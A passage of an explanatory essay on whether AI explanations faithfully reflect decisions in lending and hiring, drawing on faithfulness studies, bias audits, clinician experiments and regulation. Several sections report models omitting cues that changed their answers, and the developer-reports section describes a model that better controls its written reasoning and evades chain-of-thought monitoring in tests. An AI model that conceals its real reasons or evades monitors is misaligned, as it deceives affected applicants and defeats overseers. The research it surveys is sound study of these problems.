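Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied this test to multiple-choice exam questions, using six kinds of cue. Young (2026) reports its results in *Lie to Me*. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is accurate.

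Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue, then again with each of six cues pointing to the same wrong answer. One cue claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another claimed that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict its rate well.

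The results also depended on the cue and on who judged the reasoning:

| Cue | Acknowledged, by the main judge | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

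Young's main method was to ask another language model whether the reasoning had relied on the cue. The second method passed any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three models judged only the remaining cases. Reasoning that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds could therefore fail the first test and pass the second.

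Studies report different faithfulness rates even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) and 74.8% in Young's study. Young attributes the gap with Anthropic's figure to more explicit cues, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. An employer therefore can't assume that any one published rate applies to hiring. The low scores for opinions and earlier answers are a particular concern in hiring, since job applications often come with references and previous ratings.

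Applicants would normally read the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Using a keyword search, Young found words connected with the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword counts are rough, but a gap this large suggests that an employer can't rely on the final answer to reflect what the reasoning contained. The employer may not have the raw reasoning either. Davies and Bearman explain that developers are reluctant to release it, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models.

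*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time.

### Using the reasons to predict other decisions

Cue tests become less informative as models improve, because crude cues change fewer of a better model's answers, which leaves little to study. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help people predict the model's other decisions.

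They asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit, and to explain each judgment. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The similar cases were mostly real records that differed in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

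(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that an outsider lacks.

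But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A rejected applicant can't tell whether her explanation is one of the misleading ones.

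Research on credit decisions raises similar doubts. AlMarri (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, asked language models to predict loan defaults without training them on the task. The models identified important financial risk factors, but their explanations often disagreed with SHAP's measurements of what influenced their predictions. SHAP has its own faults, so disagreement alone doesn't show which account was wrong. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) compared stated reasons with the effects of changing the facts of a case. In their explanations, newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, left out factors that changed their decisions and emphasised others that had little influence.

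### What developers report about current models

Developers also want a model's written reasoning to be faithful, because they read it to detect misconduct. They call its usefulness for this purpose monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that monitorability was lower in the company's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra conceals its reasons when it reads a résumé.

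Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also finds its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, though the company still considers its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, but its scores for unfaithful thinking have been improving. None of the three companies publishes tests covering all the ways reasoning can be unfaithful, and they measure unfaithfulness differently, so a buyer can't easily compare their models.

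A model's stated reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if nobody has established that it is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study in which a monitor could detect when a hint from an authority had changed an answer, but seven analyses of the network's internals didn't isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Detecting the change may be enough for a developer, but an applicant needs the true reasons, so a good monitoring score is weak evidence that a rejection letter is accurate.

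### Fit without training on the task

A lender that uses a general-purpose language model hasn't fitted the model to any loans, but it can still test how well the model fits by running it on old applications and comparing the answers with verified outcomes, such as whether the borrower repaid. The lender doesn't need to reserve most of its records for training, but any records its staff use to improve the prompt no longer provide a fair test. Public data sets are risky to test on because the developer may have trained the model on them.

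If the model outputs probabilities, the lender can also check and correct their calibration, as with any other score. If it outputs only "yes" or "no", the lender has no probabilities to calibrate but can still count the model's errors.

Unlike a scorecard, a language model may give a different answer when someone rewords the instructions. A lender should run the same applications with several equivalent prompts and count how many decisions change. If an applicant passes with one wording and fails with another, the wording helped decide her case, and the reasons she receives are unlikely to mention it. The lender should repeat all these tests when the developer updates the model.

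Hiring is harder to test because employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Castleman and colleagues therefore constructed pairs of résumés in which one applicant was clearly better. They had language models write a résumé that met the requirements of each of 186 job descriptions. To create this difference, they then removed some required qualifications or added some preferred ones.

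Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better applicant in 96% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the other models were right less than 95% of the time, and models made more mistakes when the two résumés were more alike. Results were similar across three versions of the prompt. When applicants were equally qualified, the right response was to choose neither, but the models did not do so reliably. High scores on these tests are a minimum requirement, since real applicants usually have different strengths and there is no answer key for who is better.

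### Matched applicants

Researchers test for equal treatment by changing only a detail that shouldn't matter. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real American jobs. The two applicants in each pair differed only in their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. Fourteen models decided whether to call each applicant, answering with a single word.

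GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men over women, by 1.92 points, while most newer models favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

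These gaps are net figures, so they understate how often the name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had a gap of 3.01 points but gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Even the most consistent model did so in 547 pairs. If that model had cited lack of experience for one of those rejections, the reason would have been false in an important sense, because an applicant with the same experience and a different name had passed.

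The study changed only names, used one prompt and, for OpenAI's newer models, switched off the reasoning before the answer, so an employer's system might behave differently. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 620 résumés and found that the remaining prose still revealed applicants' sociocultural background, with a recovery rate of 0.757, so deleting names isn't enough to hide it. It also warns that apparent bias can be an artefact of the test, for instance if a model tends to pick the first résumé it is shown. Gao and colleagues avoided this order effect by showing the model one applicant at a time.

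### The Dutch regulator's objection

PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority's draft guidance of April 2026 does not accept a language model's account of itself as a valid explanation under the GDPR. The guidance also finds no technique that sufficiently explains opaque models, and it tells organisations to work out before using one whether they can meet their duty to explain. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using such models are unlikely to meet that duty. An article on Mondaq says the guidance implies that compliant automated decisions with an opaque language model "may be practically impossible".

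The Mondaq article replies that the law doesn't require a perfect technical reconstruction of every step. A company can still describe the data it used, its policies, the version of the model, how it validated the model and what human review is available. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment supports part of this reply, since the Court of Justice held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation and asked for intelligible reasons. But the company could describe all of this accurately and the applicant still wouldn't know which facts led to her rejection. Hogan Lovells reports that the draft interprets "logic" broadly, as mainly the relationship between a person's data and the decision, which the company's description would leave out.

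Rerunning the application with one fact changed could provide some of this explanation. In a case the draft cites, an automated system refused a Finnish man a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. He could see that he had grounds for complaint without knowing the model's parameters. A lender can produce the same kind of statement for a language model by querying it, as long as the lender keeps the model and prompt fixed and the answer stays the same under small changes of wording.

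This works best for a form with a dozen fields. A résumé or a personal letter can be changed in countless ways, and rewriting one sentence may alter several things at once. The authority's position therefore seems too strict for short, structured applications but reasonable for decisions based on free text, where a language model is most useful. Its guidance is not final. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the programme entry for a workshop the authority held in May 2026, says the authority plans to publish the guidance later in the year.

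### Letting a readable model decide

One compromise is to use the language model only to extract facts from bank statements, letters or résumés and enter them in fixed fields. A readable model then calculates the decision from those fields. Young describes a similar method, Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program and running the program produces the answer. Anyone can check how the program reached its result, but the method doesn't suit open-ended questions that can't be translated into a program.

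The lender in the first section uses a formula that starts at −3.0 and adds 0.9 for a high debt ratio and 0.5 for each late payment. An applicant with a high debt ratio, old accounts and one late payment has a sum of −1.6 and a 17% risk of default, so she should get the loan. If her bank mentioned the late payment in two letters and the language model counted it twice, her estimated risk would rise to 25% and the lender would refuse her. If the lender showed her the facts the language model extracted, she could see "late payments: 2" and correct it. If the language model had made the whole decision, its stated reasons might never have shown the mistake.

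The lender can also measure extraction errors directly by having staff read a sample of files and compare their entries with the model's. This is much easier than waiting years to find out who defaults. But as with the COMPAS questionnaire, a small error rate in each field can leave many files with at least one mistake.

The compromise works only if the fields contain facts. An applicant can check "years of experience managing staff" against her résumé, but "leadership potential: 2 out of 5" is a judgment. If that field decides who gets an interview, the opaque decision has only moved to an earlier step. The employer should also run the extraction on matched résumés, because a model that infers an applicant's background from her prose might fill in ambiguous fields differently for different groups.

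The reasons in the letter should come from the readable model's calculations. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested how well three language models could name the four factors that mattered most in a credit model's decisions. When the credit model was a logistic regression, the language models, given no worked examples, identified on average between 6% and 20% of the correct factors. A language model could still turn a correct list of reasons into plain prose, if the lender checks that it hasn't added or dropped any.

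Fixed fields also lose information. An applicant may explain in a letter that she paid late because she was in hospital, but the formula has no field for that. Adding one would help only if the lender had enough similar cases to learn how much it should count. Otherwise the language model can flag the letter for a loan officer, who can decide whether to make an exception.

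## What people do with the explanations they are given

Many organisations rely on professionals to catch a model's mistakes, and explanations are supposed to help them do it. A loan officer who reads "late payments, young accounts" beside a score should notice if those reasons don't fit the applicant. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on doctors, sometimes by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

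### A biased model with a heat map

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised experiment in the medical journal JAMA. In it, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

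The clinicians judged two cases alone, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, and six with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. One biased version rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another rated heart failure as very likely in anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to MedPath's copy of the trial registration.

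About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
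| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (the table's figures are rounded), but chance could explain the difference (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). The heat maps may still have helped, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would have made up less than two-thirds of the loss.

Jabbour says the difficulty is that a clinician has to understand what the explanation means. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone may not realize that the model is treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. The researchers who found the hospital shortcut in a pneumonia network, described earlier, also used heat maps. They could test their suspicion by comparing images and retraining the network, but a doctor with one patient can't do either.

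### Better decisions without better judgment

Wrong advice also misleads specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was simulated, so these figures don't measure how often a real product misleads radiologists.

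Explanations have often added little to the benefit of the advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which a model's predictions raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study with a contrary result. Clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations, and those who also received explanations performed better overall. The performance measure combined agreeing with correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, so explanations could raise it without making clinicians any better at recognising mistakes.

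Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is right 75% of the time. Someone who follows 80% of its advice, without knowing which advice is good, will be right 65% of the time. If an explanation persuades her to follow 90%, she will be right 70% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the same explanation will lower her accuracy from 44% to 42%. An explanation that only persuades therefore helps if the model fits well but does harm if it fits badly.

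Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found this kind of persuasion in an experiment on used-car prices. Their 240 participants received advice from a system that combined an assessment of the car's photographs with one of its specifications. Written explanations improved decisions overall by making participants follow correct advice more often, but did not help them override wrong advice. Some participants also saw the two separate assessments. They followed the advice more when the assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that the system was right 75% of the time either way. Seeing the assessments conflict did not change their decisions.

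### Citations and confidence

People may read an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, whatever the explanation contains. This habit is reasonable with human experts, who usually find it easier to give good reasons for a correct answer than a wrong one, but a program can produce a fluent explanation for either.

An explanation can also be real evidence and still mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a language-model assistant that answers questions about skin diseases and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

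The next table covers the questions on which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. It divides them by whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---:|---:|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

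When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer 92% of the time if no source seemed to support CORA, but only 35% of the time if one did. These percentages are based on few cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing but misleading sources may also have been harder.

The physicians' trust was reasonable, however. In the first column, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times, so a physician who always accepted CORA's answer would have been right in 84% of these disagreements. The actual physicians, who switched only some of the time, were right in 70%. Even in the second column, CORA was right twice as often as the physician, yet they usually rejected its answer. The physicians followed CORA too readily on some questions and too reluctantly on others. They needed to know how often CORA was right when it disagreed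 with them, which they could not learn from a citation.

Knowledge of the subject gives people some protection against wrong advice that comes with an explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues gave lay people and primary care physicians AI diagnoses of skin conditions, with explanations. The explanations made the lay participants more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. A refused loan applicant is usually more like the lay participants, because she knows her own finances but has no experience of how lending models fail.

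### When checking is cheap

People may reasonably decide that checking an explanation isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone. For example, participants estimating the calories in a photographed meal received the AI's list of ingredients, but adding up the calories for each ingredient is no easier than guessing the total.

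The researchers tested their theory in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes, people who received explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than those who received only the AI's answer. The benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

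A maze suits this approach unusually well because a drawn route is much easier to check than to find, and anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Some explanations of loan decisions are similarly easy to check. If a lender's explanation is "two late payments", an officer can look at the bank statements in a minute. But she can't tell from those statements whether two late payments deserve a full point, because that depends on thousands of other borrowers.

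Doctors can check some advice without any explanation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians difficult cases for which an AI system had recommended amounts of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of experts had already rated every possible treatment. One group saw a single recommendation, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw options to avoid.

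Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best treatments in 56.3% of decisions, although always following the recommendation would have achieved only 31.8%. When the advice was poor, they often chose a slightly different treatment that was better. Physicians who instead saw options to avoid did significantly worse, at 42.9%, even though the researchers had expected less directive advice to encourage independent thinking. Some participants wrote that the recommendation made them think again about the patient.

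This result is encouraging but limited. Physicians without AI chose a best treatment 47.1% of the time, and the improvement to 56.3% was not statistically significant. Participants also became more likely to choose exactly what the system recommended, by about the same amount for good and poor advice. The experiment varied the form of the advice but did not test explanations. Still, it suggests that experts can correct bad advice if they have the patient's data in front of them and know enough to form their own plan.

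### Explaining an unfavourable court decision

Explanations also change how people respond to decisions that affect them. Researchers at two Dublin universities asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court using AI had ruled against them, according to UCD Smurfit School's 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group received a general explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

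On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the general explanation and to 4.33 with the explanation of the recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

The researchers see this as a way to strengthen the legitimacy of court decisions. An appeal costs money and causes months of worry, so a person who learns that the court had a good reason may be better off accepting the ruling. The explanation can also matter for its own sake. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons to let people contest decisions: to correct errors and to respect their dignity. A court that explains its ruling treats the losing party as owed reasons, even if she never appeals.

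But an explanation could also discourage people who ought to appeal. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them because of an error, and without explanations half of each group appeals. With explanations, the total falls from 500 appeals to 350. That could happen in very different ways:

| | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against right decisions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 |
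| Explanations help people recognise errors | 80 | 270 | 350 |
| Explanations only reassure people | 35 | 315 | 350 |

To find out which is happening, researchers would have to give some participants a sound decision and others a mistaken one, then see whether explanations reduced appeals equally in both groups. The Dublin press release doesn't mention any such variation.

The general explanation reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the explanation of the recommendation did. This favours the more worrying interpretation, because people can't learn from a description of how a system works whether it made a mistake in their case. The importance of feeling respected also supports that interpretation, since a court can treat people with respect and still make the wrong decision. However, the average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale in every group, and what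 people say about an imaginary ruling may differ from what they would do about a real one.

An explanation meant to help people contest a decision should therefore include something they can dispute, such as the late payments in the loan example. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, add that affected people also need to know what purpose a system serves and which norms and values justify its use. An applicant who learns that a manager chose the 20% threshold to protect profits can object to that policy even if the model handled her application as intended. If the same letter told her how to appeal and by when, its reassuring tone would also be less likely to discourage her from appealing.

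### What a human reviewer needs

Adding a human reviewer, which the law often treats as a safeguard, doesn't automatically improve decisions. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Reviewers catch some mistakes in practice. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a language model to advise clinicians. The researchers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Clinicians kept 48 of these recommendations out of the final medical notes, but the other 67 were included. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant effect on how often treatment failed, so it is uncertain how much the remaining mistakes, or the model's good advice, mattered to patients.

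A reviewer first needs to know how often the model is wrong, and for whom. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an experiment with physicians, the researchers didn't tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI system, and suspect participants assumed it was error-free. In the earlier calibration example, 24% of borrowers with a predicted risk between 10% and 20% defaulted. A loan officer who knows this has a reason to recheck every approval in that band.

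She also needs evidence that the model didn't use. If she sees only the same fields as the model, she can confirm that the file lists two late payments, but not that the payments belong to the applicant. She could check that with bank statements or a call to the applicant. It may also help if she forms her own view before seeing the score. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording a clinician's first judgment, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital can then count how often clinicians changed a correct judgment to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues report that measures that make people think before they see the AI's advice, known as cognitive forcing, led them to reject more of the AI's wrong answers but also more of its right ones.

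If a proper check of a loan file takes 20 minutes, an officer can do 24 in an eight-hour day. If the lender gives her 120 files, she has four minutes for each and will have to accept most scores unchecked, however good the explanations are. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a decision, and that human intervention should not be merely symbolic. The lender could instead have her check only the 24 files where a check is most likely to matter, such as those near the threshold or unlike anything in the training data.

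A reviewer who finds a mistake must also be able to change the result. Formal permission isn't enough if using it brings extra work or scrutiny. Suppose the officer has to write a page of reasons whenever she departs from the score but nothing when she agrees, and her manager asks about every overruled refusal that ends in default. The reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests that she will agree more often, even when she has doubts. Requiring a short note whether she agrees or disagrees would reduce the imbalance.

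An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch a model's mistakes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend measuring how people respond to incorrect advice before a system goes into use. A lender could take 100 old files, alter the scores in 50 so that they contradict the documents, and ask officers to review them all. This would be a better test than looking at the share of scores they accept in daily work, which may be high simply because the model is good.

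The results need to include how often officers overrule correct scores. Suppose officers correct 60% of the wrong scores but also overturn 10% of the right ones. If the real model is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, they will correct 120 mistakes and introduce 80. If it is wrong in only 50, they will correct 30 and introduce 95. With the second model, an officer who disagrees with a score should ask the applicant for another document before changing the decision.

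## Assurance: putting the evidence together

After a lender has measured its model's fit, tested its explanations and checked whether its officers notice planted mistakes, somebody still has to decide whether the results together justify using the system on real applicants. Engineers who build aircraft and oil platforms face the same kind of decision, and many set out their reasoning in a document called an assurance case.

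### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case is a structured argument that a particular system is fit for a particular use. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) says industries adopted the method partly because of disasters. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, a public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety.

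Authors often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top. Below it they state their strategy for establishing that claim from smaller ones. Each smaller claim leads down to evidence, and the diagram also records assumptions. The lender's main claim might be: "This version of the model is fit to decide applications for personal loans of up to €10,000 at our twelve branches during 2027, with a threshold of 20%." The lender would need a new argument to use the model for mortgages.

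John Goodenough and colleagues, quoted by Porter and colleagues, say that an assurance case gives "defeasible reasons" for a claim, meaning reasons that new facts can defeat. Suppose the lender claims that its predictions are accurate at every branch and offers a calibration table as evidence. An auditor could challenge this in several ways. She might find that the claim is false, because 24% of the people with a predicted risk of 15% defaulted. She might find that the table is unreliable, because the same borrowers appear in the training and test data. Or she might accept the table but object that all the records came from one branch, so it doesn't show whether the predictions are accurate at the other eleven. A good case lists such doubts and explains how the lender checked for each of them.

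Porter and colleagues want to extend the method from safety to ethical acceptability. They would ask whether any affected group could reasonably object to the system, given how it distributes benefits and risks. Transparency has only a supporting role in their scheme. This suits lending, where an explanation does little for a wrongly refused applicant unless it helps someone find the mistake.

### The six stages of AMLAS

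In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Each of its six stages produces evidence and a section of the argument. The authors wrote it with systems such as self-driving cars in mind, but a lender could adapt it:

| Stage | What the team does | What the lender might do |
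|---|---|---|
| Scope | Describes the whole system, its surroundings and the model's part in its safety | Decide which loans the model covers and what officers do |
| Requirements | Turns safety needs into measurable targets for the model | Require predicted and actual default rates to agree within 3 points in each risk band |
| Data | Checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Compare how each branch recorded late payments |
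| Learning | Trains the model and records the reasons for its choices | Compare logistic regression with an additive model |
| Verification | Tests the model on data its developers have not seen | Give the 10,000 held-out records to a separate team |
| Deployment | Tests the model inside the full system and plans for wrong outputs | Run the model alongside the officers before it decides anything |

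If the evidence at one stage is too weak, the team returns to an earlier stage. Before anyone trains a model, a check at the data stage could reveal that only one of the lender's branches recorded late payments carefully.

The requirements stage is often the hardest, because people tend to use machine learning for tasks they can't specify exactly. In one of the York team's examples, a self-driving car must detect pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. The engineers then have to decide how precisely the model must locate each pedestrian and in what conditions. A lender can't realistically require that a model never refuse someone who would repay, so it must specify how many such refusals it will accept, and whether it will accept more of them in one group than in another.

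### What explanations add to a safety argument

AMLAS has no separate stage for explanation. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), by Yan Jia, John McDermid, Tom Lawton and Ibrahim Habli, examines where it belongs, using the example of a model that helps doctors decide when to take a patient off a ventilator. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean having to put it back, while waiting too long exposes the patient to infection and other harm.

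Nobody can write down the right moment for every patient, so engineers have no complete specification to check the model against. Explanations partly fill this gap by letting clinicians compare what the model relies on with what they know about patients. Jia and colleagues use such findings as evidence in a safety argument, and conclude that explanation methods are valuable for assuring safety but not sufficient on their own.

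Explanations are usually better at raising doubts than at removing them. Suppose half of all candidate models are sound, and experts find the explanations plausible for 95% of the sound models and 60% of the faulty ones. A plausible explanation then raises the chance that a model is sound from 50% to only 61%, but an implausible one lowers it to 11%. The asthma term in the pneumonia model was an implausible explanation. Even if every term had looked sensible, doctors would still have needed to compare the model's predictions with outcomes.

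### Bank rules after April 2026

American bank regulators have long asked for several kinds of evidence about models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to check whether a model's design made sense, compare its outputs with real outcomes, monitor it in use and have independent experts challenge it.

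On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps all four elements. The first, which it calls "conceptual soundness", covers the choice of data, assumptions and method. Where theory is hard to apply, the agencies say that measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical. An explanation can therefore count as evidence about a model's design, but comparing the model's outputs with outcomes is a separate task. The people who challenge a model need enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed.

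But the agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records.

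The agencies also changed their 2011 definition of model risk, which was the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused models. The 2026 definition covers only "adverse financial consequences". A bank loses some profit when its model refuses reliable borrowers, but it rarely notices the loss. A bank could therefore manage its own financial risk well and still treat many applicants unjustly.

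SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, including large language models, or AI agents, which take actions on their own. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners who assess these systems. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that the framework has 16 components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance, but creates no new requirements for banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework's language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

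The regulators have not settled their approach. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), an OCC report in May 2026 named "lack of explainability" and still-developing validation methods among the challenges of advanced AI. The three agencies have announced plans to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

### Learning assurance in European aviation

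Aviation regulators are stricter and require manufacturers to have safety-critical systems certified before anyone flies with them. The usual standards for aircraft software assume that engineers write requirements and then show that the software meets them. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the existing standards are insufficient for such systems and that no certification process for them exists yet.

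The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" for machine-learning systems. This covers everything developers do to show, with sufficient confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process well enough for the model to reach the required performance. Developers must first define the conditions in which the model has to work, including the range and distribution of each relevant input. They then check whether the data represent those conditions and decide how the model should handle inputs outside them. A lender could do the same by listing the ages, incomes, regions and loan sizes its model covers, and sending every other application to a loan officer.

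EASA treats explainability as a complement to learning assurance and distinguishes between engineers' and pilots' needs. Engineers need explanations during development and when they investigate events after a flight. Pilots need explanations they can use in the cockpit, which may be much shorter. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. Evidence that the system performs reliably falls separately under AI assurance, so a developer can't replace it with a clear explanation.

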